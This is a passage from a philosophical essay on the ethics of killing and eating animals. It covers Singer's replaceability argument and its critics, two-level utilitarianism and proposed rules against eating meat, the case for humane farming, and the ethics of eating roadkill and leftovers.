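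Defenders of animal rights can take the clones as proof that the argument is unsound. Singer responded differently and received a good deal of abuse for it. Jeff McMahan (2025) recounts in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that by 1985 Singer had accepted that if some animals are replaceable, then newborn babies are too.

### Why not count only existing beings?

The prior-existence view would solve the whole problem, but Singer rejected it because of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a serious disability unless she takes a harmless pill. A second woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that if she waits three months she will have a healthy child. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Both children have lives worth living, and most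 people think the women acted equally wrongly. But only the first woman harmed her child, because the second woman's child would never have existed if she had waited. To explain why the second woman acted wrongly, we have to count the better life of a child she never had, and the prior-existence view doesn't allow this.

Singer thinks the same holds for climate change. A policy of burning cheap fuel changes who meets whom and who has children, so the people living in a hotter world in 300 years could not complain that they would have been better off under another policy, because they would not have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the prior-existence view cannot explain why burning the fuel wrongs anyone or is wrong at all.

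McMahan agrees that Parfit's case is a problem for the prior-existence view but denies that it supports replacement. Each of Parfit's women has one child whatever she does, whereas a farmer who replaces a cow causes more animals to exist than one who keeps her, and this may make a moral difference. McMahan compares saving the life of a 20-year-old, who will live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Each choice adds 60 years of good life, yet it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the existing one. Parfit never claimed that we do. A strict adherent of the total view must hold that the two choices are equally good, side effects apart.

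### Self-aware and merely conscious beings

Singer needed a way to accept that some beings are replaceable without accepting that all are, and in *Practical Ethics* he looked for one in the distinction between self-aware and merely conscious beings. He was then a preference utilitarian, and counted the satisfaction of wants rather than pleasure. A self-aware being knows that it exists over time and may want to finish its studies, raise its young or simply go on living, so killing it frustrates those wants. A merely conscious being feels pleasure and pain but has no thought of its own future, so a painless death frustrates none of its wants.

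Singer illustrates this with merely conscious animals that fall asleep. They expect nothing before they lose consciousness, and when they wake they do not know that they existed before. If someone kills them in their sleep and creates the same number of similar animals, then from the animals' point of view this is no different from an ordinary night. For such beings, he wrote, birth and death "cancel each other out." Their pain still matters as much as anyone's, so Singer does not think that we may treat them as we like while they are alive.

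### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, argued that this distinction fails. Preference utilitarianism still requires us to produce the greatest total, but of satisfied preferences rather than pleasure. Singer allowed that a person's preferences, including the desire to live, could be outweighed by the preferences of others. Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If they can, a farmer may replace a cow and a tyrant may replace his subjects, so long as the replacements' preferences are at least as strong and as likely to be satisfied.

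Singer answered that satisfying an existing want differs from creating a want in order to satisfy it. We have a reason to give a thirsty man water, but no reason to make him thirsty so that we can give him water. People do sometimes create wants on purpose, for example by taking a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but they do it for the pleasure, which they already wanted. Singer therefore proposed that creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit. A new being whose wants are all satisfied brings the ledger back to zero, so it cannot make up for the frustrated wants of the being killed to make room for it.

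This "debit" model also explains why most people think it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not a duty to have one who will be happy. The miserable child's debits remain, while the happy child's are cancelled.

Nobody satisfies every desire, which is a problem for Singer's debit model. Suppose a woman forms 100 equally strong desires and satisfies 95 of them. Most of us would say she did very well, but on the debit model she ends with a balance of minus five, so it would have been better, other things being equal, if she had never been born. By the same reasoning, this is true of everyone. Singer tested this conclusion on an imaginary "Peopled Universe," full of love, friendship, knowledge and art as good as Shakespeare's, whose inhabitants die with a few wishes unfulfilled. On the debit model, this universe is worse than one with no sentient life. Singer found this unbelievable,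 though he admitted that a determined preference utilitarian could accept it and attribute our reluctance to an evolved instinct to reproduce.

To solve this problem, he added a second kind of value, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. On this view, the Peopled Universe is better than an empty one because of its happiness, and perhaps also its love and knowledge. He conceded that this gave up a great advantage of utilitarianism, since with only one basic value there is no need to explain how to weigh it against others.

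McMahan shows that the trade-off reopens Hart's question. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the debits that come with it, then enough happiness in new lives can also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to go on living. Persons would then be replaceable, though perhaps only by several others at once. If no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire, persons are not replaceable, but having children is wrong. McMahan also objects that, on the debit model, satisfying a desire only returns us to zero and so can never make anyone's life go well. A theory that places the whole good of life in satisfied desires cannot accept that.

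Singer partly conceded this point in 2011, in reply to a comment by the philosopher Leslie Francis. He agreed that credits can outweigh debits, and said he had meant only that creating a being with an *equally* good life does not make up for a killing. He did not claim to have shown that killing someone could never be justified because a being with a much better life would take their place.

### Back to pleasure

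Singer has since abandoned preference utilitarianism. Singer (2025), *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, explains that his doubts began around the time the third edition of *Practical Ethics* was due at the publisher, and he offers this as his excuse for the book's awkward combination of two values. He credits McMahan with showing the difficulties this combination led to. Discussions with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, his co-author on *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is the most defensible version of the theory.

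This makes it harder to object to replacement, for people as well as cows. A hedonist gives a woman's wish to go on living no weight of its own. Her death destroys the pleasure ahead of her, but a new person could have as much. The hedonist can still point out that people would live in terror if they knew that others might kill and replace them, while cows would know nothing about it. This is an excellent reason against any public practice of replacing people, but it doesn't apply to a perfectly secret killing, much as in the story of Aunt Bea.

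It is unclear how far Singer now accepts the replacement argument. Delon reads his turn to hedonism as an endorsement of the argument in its full scope. McMahan finds the discussion in the 2014 book brief and inconclusive. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer wrote that he was still unsure whether it is good to bring happy beings into existence and whether this can justify killing them.

### Utilitarians who reject replacement

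McMahan thinks it matters little in this dispute whether utilitarians count pleasures or preferences, and much more whether they hold the total view or the prior-existence view. Some utilitarians have chosen the prior-existence view because they think it better states what utilitarians care about.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak made this case in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013). She argues that welfare is always someone's welfare, and that the point of increasing it is to make individuals better off. Killing a happy cow makes her worse off than she would have been, because she loses good years of life. Creating another cow makes nobody better off, because if the farmer had not bred the new cow, she would not have existed to miss out. The farmer who kills and replaces has therefore harmed the first cow without benefiting any other animal. In the invented example, the later cows do enjoy 18 units,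 but these do not compensate anyone for the 18 units that the first cow lost.

Salt used his point about non-existence to deny that the pig gains by being born. Višak makes better use of it by denying that such a gain can compensate for a death.

The prior-existence view has trouble with miserable lives. If a being cannot gain by coming into existence, it seems that it cannot lose by it either. The view then gives no reason, apart from the effects on others, against creating a creature whose whole life will be agony. Singer and McMahan both think this rules the view out. A defender of the view could reply that the creature's agony counts once it exists, and that we will then have to do whatever we can to relieve it. But if nothing can be done, the defender still needs to explain why it was wrong to create the creature. This gap is especially embarrassing for defenders of animals, because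 the clearest objection to breeding a battery hen is that her life will be wretched.

The total view has no such gap, but its adherents must treat a death and a failure to conceive as the same sort of loss. Each side has to accept a conclusion that most people find incredible. I don't expect either to persuade the other by producing more cases.

### A cow on her way to better grass

One objection to Singer's distinction between self-aware and merely conscious beings is that ordinary farm animals also have interests that reach into the future. Lori Gruen, commenting on his chapter, describes a cow who sets off for another part of the pasture because the grass is greener there. If someone kills her painlessly on the way, she does not get what she wanted. Chickens gather material for a nest and choose where to build it. Animals can have such aims without any idea of life or death, but they have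 to stay alive to achieve them. Gruen concludes that killing and replacing animals is ethically problematic even on the pasture farms that Pollan admires.

Singer largely agreed. He cited studies that appear to show scrub jays anticipating the future, and said that since the second edition of *Practical Ethics* he had come to see the difference between minds as one of degree. He now thought it wrong to kill an animal of the sort Gruen describes, even painlessly, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future. This leaves few of the animals people commonly eat in the class he had called replaceable, though he doubted whether any fish can consciously plan.

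Other critics deny that an animal's awareness of its future matters so much. Peter Carruthers, in *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, argues that something can harm us without our ever knowing of it. If a crooked lawyer cheats a man out of a legacy from an uncle he had never heard of, the man is worse off because he misses what the money would have brought him. Death harms a cow in the same way. Carruthers also argues that a preference utilitarian cannot count only the desires a being has now. He imagines David, who is so depressed today that he has no wish to live, but will be himself again tomorrow. Killing David today would plainly be wrong, and the reason must be the desires he will have. The same reason applies to killing a sleeping calf, which will also have desires.

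Carruthers, who is not a utilitarian, concludes that all utilitarians must think it directly wrong, in nearly all cases, to kill an animal. His argument shows that a painless death is a loss to the animal, but not that a new animal cannot make up for that loss. A utilitarian who holds the total view can accept everything he says about the calf and still replace it. To rule out replacement, a utilitarian also needs Višak's claim about compensation.

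McMahan takes a position in between. He thinks that the strength of a being's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely the being's mind now is connected with its mind then, through, for example, memory and intention. Even bare continuity of consciousness counts for something, since you would have reason to dread being tortured even if you knew that all your memories and beliefs would be erased first. But the connection is weak in a newborn baby or a simple animal, so the interest in living on is weak, and a good enough replacement can outweigh it. A normal adult's interest is vastly stronger, but enough happy newcomers would still outweigh it in any utilitarian sum that counts them, which is one reason McMahan is not a utilitarian. He relies instead on moral constraints against killing persons, which he thinks are weaker for beings with simpler minds.

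### Theories and convictions

Utilitarians who accept that some painless killing is permissible do not usually regret this conclusion, because they think killing a cow is wrong only because of what she and others lose by it. If she has a good life that she would not otherwise have had, dies without fear, and leaves nobody worse off on balance, they see nothing to object to. An abolitionist has to prefer an empty hillside to one with contented sheep that will one day die quickly, and to a believer in the total view this looks like a preference for less happiness. The abolitionist can fairly ask why the farmer doesn't let the sheep grow old. Delon points out that the replaceability argument assumes farmers cannot afford to keep happy animals without killing them in their prime.

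Singer also does not extend this permission to people who buy ordinary commercial meat. But he maintained that he was willing to eat the lamb killed by a car in Diamond's example, and he compared people who think meat wrong in all circumstances to absolute pacifists and people who would never tell a lie. Regan had suggested that a theory of rights would mean Singer did not have to investigate what would happen if we changed our diet. Singer replied that this was like telling the President that, since resisting aggression is always legitimate, he need not find out what a nuclear response to the Soviet Union would do.

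This reflects Singer's distrust of settled convictions in general, not only those about animals. Many philosophers test a moral theory against our firmest convictions, as scientists test a theory against observations. "Our moral convictions are not reliable data for testing ethical theories," Singer wrote, and he applied the rule to himself. Regan seemed to expect him to drop utilitarianism if it failed to support vegetarianism, but Singer answered that this would repeat Whewell's mistake. He has also applied the rule to his opponents' theories. When the contractarian Jan Narveson denied that we owe animals anything, Singer noted, much as Regan had, that the view would also leave some human beings unprotected, but he did not regard this as a refutation.

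Singer has not always kept to the rule against using convictions about cases to test theories. He rejected the prior-existence view because it cannot explain why Parfit's second woman acts wrongly, and he added happiness to the debit model because it seemed obvious to him that the Peopled Universe is better than an empty one. He could say that he distrusts only convictions with a suspect origin, such as those formed in a society that lives off animals. But he had himself suggested a suspect origin for our preference for a peopled universe, the instinct to reproduce, and he kept the preference anyway. If convictions about cases may count against the prior-existence view, it is hard to see why the conviction that nobody may kill and replace the cloned children should not count against the total view.

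## The reply that consequentialists should adopt strict rules

R. M. Hare accepted the replaceability argument, but he thought that people who work out the consequences of each act will usually act worse than people who follow a few simple principles. Consequentialists can therefore answer Regan and Francione by holding that only consequences make acts right or wrong, while deciding what to eat by a rule that they do not reconsider at every meal. Singer and others have proposed a rule against killing animals for food.

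### What makes an act right, and how to decide

A criterion of rightness is the principle that makes acts right or wrong, while a decision procedure is the set of principles a person uses to decide what to do. The two can differ, because aiming directly at a goal is not always the best way to reach it. A driver who wants to keep everyone safe does better to stop at every red light than to judge at each junction whether stopping is worthwhile, even though stopping on an empty road does no good. She adopts the rule for the sake of safety, but she decides whether to stop by looking only at the light.

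John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, apply the distinction to farming. Their criterion of rightness is the hedonistic utilitarianism that Singer now holds, applied to all present and future sentient beings. They think hardly anyone should use this criterion to make everyday choices, and that most people should instead try to do as much good as they can, but only in ways that respect rights, sustain caring relationships and build good character. Mill and Sidgwick had already said much the same, so utilitarians did not invent this idea to answer defenders of animals.

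Rule consequentialists also recommend rules, but they make them part of the criterion of right and wrong, so that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. For Hare, John and Sebo, the results of the act itself still determine whether it was right, so a person who obeys the best possible rule can sometimes act wrongly.

### The archangel and the prole

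Richard Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out which act or principle would have the best results. At the intuitive level, she acts on principles she has already absorbed, such as keeping promises, without asking what good they will do in each case. Philosophers call this theory two-level utilitarianism. Hare first presented it in 1976 and developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). According to *Richard Hare*, a short biography, his former student Singer said at his memorial service in 2002 that the distinction was one of Hare's three great achievements.

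Hare explained this with two imaginary characters. The archangel has none of our mental limitations and always knows which option would do the most good, so he can think critically all the time and needs no rules. The prole has such severe limitations that he would do best never to think critically. Hare thought that each of us has something of both, to a degree that varies with the person and the occasion. He thought we should live mostly by intuitive principles, and turn to critical thinking when those principles conflict, when a situation is too unfamiliar for them, or when we have the time and calm to ask whether they are still the right ones.

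Hare meant his principles to be firmer than rules of thumb. He thought people should absorb them so deeply that they feel guilty even about considering a breach, because otherwise they would drop a principle whenever it became inconvenient. But he did not regard the principles as the foundation of morality. According to *Moral Thinking*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, he criticised philosophers who did, whom he called intuitionists, for stopping at everyday principles when only critical thinking can justify or correct them.

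The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains how Hare thought we should choose our principles. A principle's observance utility is the good that would come of people actually doing what it requires, and its acceptance utility is the good that comes of their accepting it and trying to follow it. In the entry's example, a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it honestly. But people who want an affair easily persuade themselves that the marriage is breaking up anyway, so the flat prohibition may do more good in practice. A principle that permits meat only from animals that lived well could likewise do more good than a ban on all meat if everyone applied it honestly, but less in practice.

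The theory supports the reply that many consequentialists make about Aunt Bea, and Hare could use it in similar cases. If a sheriff could stop a mob from lynching many people by executing a single suspect, the idea would horrify us. That horror is no evidence against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian has good reason to want sheriffs who would never consider it. Bernard Williams doubted that anyone can wholeheartedly hold a principle against such acts while regarding it as a means to good results.

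Singer has reasoned in the same way about cruelty to human beings. In the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), R. G. Frey asked whether a preference utilitarian must weigh a rapist's desires against those of his victim. Singer answered that at the most fundamental level all desires do count, "horrible as it may sound." But he argued that torture victims suffer far more than sadists would without torture, so we rightly make it a crime, teach people to find it repugnant, and then give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. A utilitarian could treat the taste for meat in much the same way, counting it when she chooses her rule about eating animals and ignoring it when she decides what to eat.

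### Why calculating each time can do worse

Sebo (2019) pointed out in a talk to effective altruists that we make thousands of decisions a day. Anyone who weighed every alternative before each one would have little time to do anything else. To calculate the effects of buying one lamb chop, a shopper would need to know how the lamb lived and died, whether the farmer will breed another because of the purchase, what else the land could have produced, and what she would otherwise have eaten. Stephen Clark, commenting on Singer's chapter from a broadly animal-rights position, quoted the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley's remark that a man who measures without knowing either the measure or the thing measured "can be no more exact than he is modest." Clark doubted that we know enough about other beings' preferences, or about the results of our own actions, to decide by calculating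 consequences.

Francione made a similar complaint about Singer's followers. A two-level utilitarian can agree with it and add that it is often easier to know about a class of choices than about a single one. A shopper cannot find out how a particular chicken lived, but John and Sebo report that about 99.9 per cent of American chickens raised for meat, and 98.2 per cent of those kept for eggs, live in what regulators call concentrated animal feeding operations. For meat chickens, these are sites with upward of 37,500 birds. If the lives of these birds are as bad as John and Sebo think, a rule against eating chicken will give the right answer nearly every time.

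Some of the difficulty remains, because someone has to choose the rule. Regan doubted that Singer had shown that abolishing factory farming would do more good than harm, and anyone who adopts a rule for its good effects still has to answer that doubt. But she needs to do so only once or twice in her life, when she has time to read and think, rather than each time she chooses a meal.

Hunger matters because it can lead a person who calculates to deceive herself. Each estimate about the lamb is a little uncertain, so she can shift each one slightly toward the answer she wants. A simple rule leaves her less to adjust.

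A person's choice of meal also affects what she will do later. Sebo stressed that habits, character and social surroundings steer most of what we do, whether or not we are thinking about it, so each meal is partly practice for the next. If she counts the effects on the lamb and the farmer, she should also count the effects on her own habits and on the people eating with her, because these consequences count as much as any others. Sebo advised using quiet moments to ask what the world should be like in the long run, what institutions would make it so, and what roles, rules and character traits would help bring them about. In ordinary life we should concentrate on the roles and rules, and we may lose sight of the aim of doing the most good. He thought we should still calculate sometimes, because people who never consider the expected consequences will not notice when their rules have stopped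 doing good.

### Singer's slope and his simple principle

Singer had used an argument of this kind before Hare published his theory. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he wrote that if we kill an animal merely to satisfy our taste for a certain food, we are treating it only as a means to our end. He predicted that in time we would come to see pigs, cattle and chickens as things for us to use, however compassionate we were. If keeping their meat affordable then required small changes to their living conditions, we would be unlikely to look at those changes too critically. He thought factory farms simply apply technology to this way of seeing animals.

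Leslie Pickering Francis and Richard Norman took Singer's remark about means and ends as a sign that he had fallen back on Kant. He replied in 1980 that they had left out the sentences that followed. A Kantian thinks it is wrong in itself to treat someone merely as a means, whereas Singer was objecting to the results of getting used to doing so. He called this an indirect objection, and it applies even when painlessly killing a happy animal raises no direct one.

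He admitted that this is a slippery slope argument, a kind he had himself criticised in the debate over euthanasia. He wrote that whether the danger of sliding is real or imaginary is a matter of judgement in each case, and that he might not have been critical enough of his own use of the argument. The history of farming gives the argument some support, since farmers in rich countries moved most of their chickens and pigs indoors and most of their customers went on buying. But people had seen animals as things to use for thousands of years before anyone built a factory farm, so that attitude cannot have been enough to produce one. Cheap feed, drugs and machinery must have played a part. A country with firm welfare laws might be able to go on eating animals without sliding into factory farming.

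In a passage of *Practical Ethics* that John and Sebo quote, Singer repeated his warning that people who kill animals for food learn to see them as things at their disposal. To encourage better attitudes, he thought, "it may be best to make it a simple principle" not to kill animals for food, except where people need to do so to survive. He meant the principle to cover animals that are not self-conscious, which his theory at the time classed as replaceable. The rule would therefore protect animals whose painless killing his criterion of rightness might permit.

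The rule is less strict than it appears. It forbids killing for food, so it allows eating a lamb that a car has hit. Singer also wrote only that it "may" be best, and he has sometimes favoured something looser. In an interview with the Vegan Society's magazine, quoted in *Peter Singer and the "Luxury" of Death* on Francione's website, Abolitionist Approach, he said that if we are concerned about suffering rather than killing, he could imagine a world in which people mostly eat plants but occasionally enjoy free-range eggs, or even meat from animals that had good lives. It is hard to see how such a world would last if he was right that eating animals leads us to regard them as objects.

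### John and Sebo's argument

John and Sebo direct their argument against what Henry Salt called the logic of the larder. They quote a version by the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2002 that buying meat from animals whose lives are worth living does more good than buying asparagus, so "meat is moral, and veggies are immoral." They accept in theory that if farming benefited animals and everyone else on balance, supporting it would be permissible and perhaps a duty. But they think that even treating the question as open usually does harm through its effects on individuals and society.

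John and Sebo's argument about individuals starts from the idea that eating animals leads people to think less of them. Feminist philosophers such as Carol Adams and Lori Gruen had long said this, and John and Sebo cite psychological experiments that support it. Someone who thinks of cows as food will tend to credit them with less feeling and less moral importance, and this will influence how she votes, what she says to her friends, which charities she supports and how else she is willing to treat animals. John and Sebo add that a conscientious omnivore, who means to eat only animals that were treated well, will probably eat others too. She will tell herself that it is a family dinner, or that the restaurant probably buys from good farms, or she will just see something she likes on the menu.

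Sebo gave himself as an example in his talk. After about six years as a vegan, he began to eat roadkill and food that shops had thrown away, reasoning that this did no harm. He enjoyed it, and immediately found himself reading the meat section of menus and having to talk himself out of ordering from it. His experience bears on Singer's willingness to eat the lamb, because it suggests that a harmless meal could lead to a harmful one. However, this is one man's report, and he says he resisted the temptation.

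An obvious objection to this argument is that the omnivore could eat meat from good farms and refuse the rest. Nobody forces her to cheat, so it seems odd that her own weakness should make it wrong for her to eat a meal that does no harm. John and Sebo recognise that their argument depends on actualism, the disputed view that whether I ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if I did it, including what I would freely do afterwards. On the rival view, possibilism, I ought to do it if it belongs to the best course of action open to me, even if I would not in fact complete that course. A possibilist can therefore tell the omnivore to eat meat only from good farms, while an actualist will advise her to avoid meat if she knows that eating it would lead her to eat other meat too.

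The argument about society has the same two steps. People judge what is acceptable partly by what the law allows and what they see others doing. If a country permits farmers to confine and kill animals, its citizens will conclude that most of their neighbours approve of the practice and are probably right to approve. Farming therefore helps make itself seem acceptable, and the industry's advertisements make it familiar while hiding what happens on farms. John and Sebo compare this to the activist and scholar Angela Davis's argument that films have made prisons so familiar that people can hardly imagine a world without them, though few people see inside one.

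John and Sebo also doubt that a society could keep farming within humane limits. Producers in rich countries sell large quantities of meat only because they produce it cheaply, by giving animals little space and veterinary care and breeding them to grow so fast that it damages their health. John and Sebo suspect that reversing these practices would raise prices so much that only the very wealthy could afford the meat. Herders and small farmers in poorer countries might give their animals decent lives for now, but competition could eventually push them toward industrial methods too.

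John and Sebo think the social effects are very important because the attitudes of future generations will determine how people treat an enormous number of animals, and perhaps digital beings as well. This does not show which policy is best. Even a slight effect on attitudes could outweigh everything else, so we need to know which way the effect goes. John and Sebo give reasons for thinking that legal farming makes people care less about animals, but they do not estimate the size of the effect. A law requiring good conditions on every farm might also teach people that animals matter, although less clearly than abolition would.

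John and Sebo conclude that consequentialists should adopt principles that require reducing the number of farmed animals and forbid eating them in all but the most exceptional cases. An exception must be a case that might also justify suspending a human right, such as when killing one person would save a million. People who need meat to survive may qualify, though they think such cases are rarer than conscientious omnivores suppose.

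They are less sure about other uses of animals. They expect eggs, dairy, leather and experiments to affect our attitudes less than meat does, and they suggest that a plastic containing traces of an animal by-product may have no effect, since nobody who uses it thinks of an animal. They also accept that some people may be able to eat meat without thinking less of animals. But since we cannot reliably detect our own biases through introspection, they advise everyone to assume they are biased. They admit that a utilitarian who is free to choose her own rules may be tempted to pick the ones she finds convenient.

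Anyone who follows such a rule will sometimes do the wrong thing by the utilitarian criterion. Suppose a guest on a remote hill farm refuses a stew made from a sheep that had a long and good life. Her hosts are hurt, they throw the stew away, and her refusal changes nobody's attitudes. By the utilitarian criterion, she ought to have eaten it. But she could not have been certain that this was an exception, and a habit of looking for exceptions would have led her to do more harm over her lifetime. John and Sebo call such acts blameless wrongdoing. They accept that any workable rule will lead to some, since no one "short of an archangel" can choose the best act every time. A defender of the rights view would find the description strange, because he thinks the guest did nothing wrong.

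### A thousand meals

The strength of the case for a strict rule depends on some numbers that nobody has measured, but an invented example can show how they matter. Suppose a man will be offered meat at 1,000 meals. On balance, eating it would do 1 unit of good at each of 50 meals and 10 units of harm at each of the other 950. If he follows a strict rule and always refuses, he does no good or harm and scores zero. An archangel would eat meat at only the right 50 meals and score 50.

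Suppose the man recognises all the good meals but misjudges 5 per cent of the bad ones. He then eats, on average, 47.5 bad meals (950 × 0.05), which do 475 units of harm. The good meals add only 50 units, so his score is minus 425, and he would have done better to refuse everything. Five bad meals, about 0.5 per cent of the 950, are enough to cancel all the good he does. The strict rule is therefore better for him unless he judges at least about 99.5 per cent of the bad meals correctly.

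Now suppose that 500 meals are good and 500 are bad, and that eating a good one gains 1 unit and eating a bad one loses 1. If he eats all the good meals and mistakenly eats 5 per cent of the bad ones, he gains 500 and loses 25. Even if he ate every bad meal too, he would score zero, the same as under the strict rule of refusing every meal. The strict rule could do better only if he also refused some good meals by mistake, and his judgement would then have to be worse than tossing a coin.

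In general, the strict rule does better when the man's error rate on bad meals is higher than the total possible good divided by the total possible harm. That threshold is about 0.5% (50/9,500) in one case and 100% (500/500) in the other. So people who agree about human weakness may still disagree about the rule, only because they disagree about how many farms treat animals well.

The example leaves out the effect on attitudes. If each of the 50 good meals also makes the man think a little less of animals, and this does more than 1 unit of harm per meal, then none of those meals is good, and the strict rule is better even if he never makes a mistake. But people break strict rules too. A man who vows never to eat meat but gives in at 2 per cent of the bad meals does 190 units of harm (19 × 10). As Hare saw, we have to compare what people do once they have accepted each rule.

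Some rules fall between the two extremes. Suppose the man eats meat only at his sister's farm, where he knows how the animals live. He gets 20 of the good meals and is deceived about only one bad meal in the thousand. He scores 10 (20 − 10), which is better than refusing everything. Two-level utilitarianism therefore favours the rule that would do the most good if real people accepted it, which need not be the strictest.

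### Hare, Varner and humane farming

Hare chose a looser rule. He called himself a demi-vegetarian, which he defined as someone who "eats little meat, and is careful what kinds" (essay quoted on the blog Animal Ethics, 2005). He and his wife ate little or no meat at home, except when they had guests who they thought would dislike a vegetarian meal. They occasionally ate it in restaurants when there was no obvious alternative. He said gardening had done more than argument to make him nearly a vegetarian.

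His case for the rule depended partly on the replaceability argument. He also thought that demi-vegetarians influence the market far more than full vegetarians do, presumably because a farmer has a reason to please people who might buy his meat if he treated his animals better, but not people who never will.

Gary Varner developed a position like Hare's in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012). Berkey's (2012) review praised the book's philosophical sophistication and use of empirical research. Varner divides sentient beings into three groups. Persons can tell the story of their own lives, which takes language, and he sees no good evidence that any nonhuman animal can do this. Near-persons have some sense of themselves over time. He includes great apes, dolphins, elephants and some birds of the crow family in this group, and thinks rats and monkeys may belong there too. Most other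 vertebrates, including most farmed animals, are "merely sentient".

Varner thinks every society should adopt a rule against killing sentient animals unnecessarily. He believes industrial farming and fishing break this rule because they sacrifice animals' most basic interests for much less important human ones. But he counts a killing as necessary if it is part of a practice that has the best results overall, and because he accepts the replaceability argument, he thinks some humane farming will meet this standard. Which practices meet it depends on the circumstances, so he suggests that Native Americans may once have been justified in driving bison to their deaths, even though this caused great suffering, but that people with modern alternatives would not be.

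His favourite example of what farming could become is the Buffalo Commons, a proposal to support the shrinking towns of the Great Plains with wind farms and vast unfenced herds of bison. Ranchers would select and kill animals on the range, with little pain or disturbance to the herd. He also considers growing meat from cells, but does not fully endorse it because it would reduce the number of animals and so might reduce total happiness. He admires activists who eat no animals, and thinks they may gradually change what everyone else finds acceptable, but he believes it would be wrong to force their way of life on society now.

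### Delon's reply

Delon accepts two-level utilitarianism for the sake of argument but thinks that Hare and Varner draw the wrong conclusion from it. He supposes that archangels could run the Buffalo Commons so well that it produced more happiness than any other use of the land. Even then, the right rule for us would depend on how ordinary people behave after accepting it.

Promoting humane farming also uses time and money that campaigners could spend on something else. Humane farms are likely to supply only a small part of the market, so a campaign for cheap plant-based food might do far more good, even if humane farming did no harm. Delon doubts that demi-vegetarians have the influence Hare claimed for them. Farmers earn money by turning feed and labour into meat efficiently, and they improve conditions mainly when well-off customers will pay for it.

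Delon also thinks that promoting humane farming may entrench meat-eating. If most people eat a little meat, everyone will go on assuming that animals are food, and demi-vegetarians may feel that they have done their share and go no further. He concedes that a goal can be so distant that it discourages people, but he thinks that a goal very close to people's existing habits will hardly change those habits. Hare and Varner, by contrast, see demi-vegetarianism as a step toward better treatment of animals.

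Delon adds an argument from Varner's later work on pets. Varner wrote in 2017 that loving another sentient being requires us not to think of it as replaceable, so people should not think of their pets that way. Delon asks why the rule should be different for pigs and cows, especially if humane farms could only ever feed a few people. Farm animals could earn their keep through tourism, therapy or work, and live out their lives. A defender of Varner could answer that very few farm animals would be kept this way, so the alternative for most of them is not to exist, but this persuades only people who think it matters that these animals exist.

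There is little evidence about which rule does more good. Delon describes his own empirical claims as speculative, and Varner agrees that it is an empirical question whether demi-vegetarianism or veganism makes better propaganda. Some advocates cite research finding that people who buy animal products with labels such as "humane" may be more likely to become vegetarian or vegan later. Dorf on Law's *The Fallacy of the Claim That "Research" Shows That "Humane Meat" Brings People Closer to Veganism* (2014) objects that this is only a correlation. People who care about animals are more likely both to buy such products and to give up meat, so the same pattern might appear even if the labels delayed their giving up meat. The finding therefore neither vindicates Hare nor counts against him.

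Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the rule a person should follow from the rule she should recommend. Delon points out that one campaign might reduce meat-eating more than another, whether or not we should live by its message. A woman who knows that she makes excuses may do best never to eat meat, but may still persuade more of her neighbours by asking them to eat less. Singer has written that it is probably a good thing if different people and organisations promote different goals, and Varner and Delon both take the remark seriously. They still disagree about the final goal, which Delon thinks should not be humane farming.

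## Whether using an animal is wrong when it does no harm

John and Sebo argue that we should avoid animal products because eating them leads us to care less about animals. Many defenders of animals object that treating an animal as food or property is wrong in itself, even if it changes nobody's attitudes. The clearest test of this claim is harmless use, in which we use an animal, its body or its products without leaving any animal worse off.

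### Roadkill and leftovers

Singer's utilitarianism counts interests, and a lamb killed by a car has none left, so eating it harms no one. *It's Okay to Eat Humans*, a post on the blog Wonder and Aporia, takes the same view of a dead deer and adds that finding the meal disgusting does not make it wrong.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks vegetarians have a duty to eat roadkill. In Salon's *We must eat more roadkill. Yes, even you vegetarians* (2015), he starts from the usual argument that we must not buy factory-farmed meat because doing so supports extensive and unnecessary harm. This argument obliges us to eat something else, which could be roadkill as well as vegetables. Growing vegetables also kills some small animals, through ploughing, harvesting and pesticides. People dispute how many, but eating a deer that is already dead kills no more. In ShARC's *The best argument against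 veganism*, a vegan who had worked on the ethics of veganism for years suggests that Bruckner's argument might be the best one.

A utilitarian compares eating a roadkill deer with the best alternative, not just with leaving it in the ditch. C. E. Abbate concludes in *Save the Meat for Cats* that in most cases people should eat plants and leave the roadkill to cats. Cats, unlike people, need meat, so feeding them the deer may replace farmed meat, while a vegetarian who ate it would otherwise have eaten plants such as lentils. A use that harms no animal can therefore still be wrong by utilitarian standards if another use would have done more good.

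Eating leftover ham sandwiches after a meeting is a slightly different case. The pig was harmed, but eating a sandwich that would otherwise be thrown away does it no further harm. A utilitarian will approve as long as eating the leftovers does not lead someone to order more ham next time. Milburn and Fischer (2021), in *The freegan challenge to veganism*, report a surprising consensus among vegan philosophers that freeganism, the practice of eating animal products that would otherwise go to waste, is permissible.

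Milburn considers several objections to the practice, including that people who engage in it benefit from others' wrongdoing and that it disrespects the corpse, but still finds the case for it compelling in many circumstances. The objection about wrongdoing seems too broad. A patient who receives a murder victim's kidney benefits from the murder, and hardly anyone thinks the patient does wrong. If the two cases differ, it is probably because the victim or the family agreed to the transplant, and the objection then depends on what we may do with a body.

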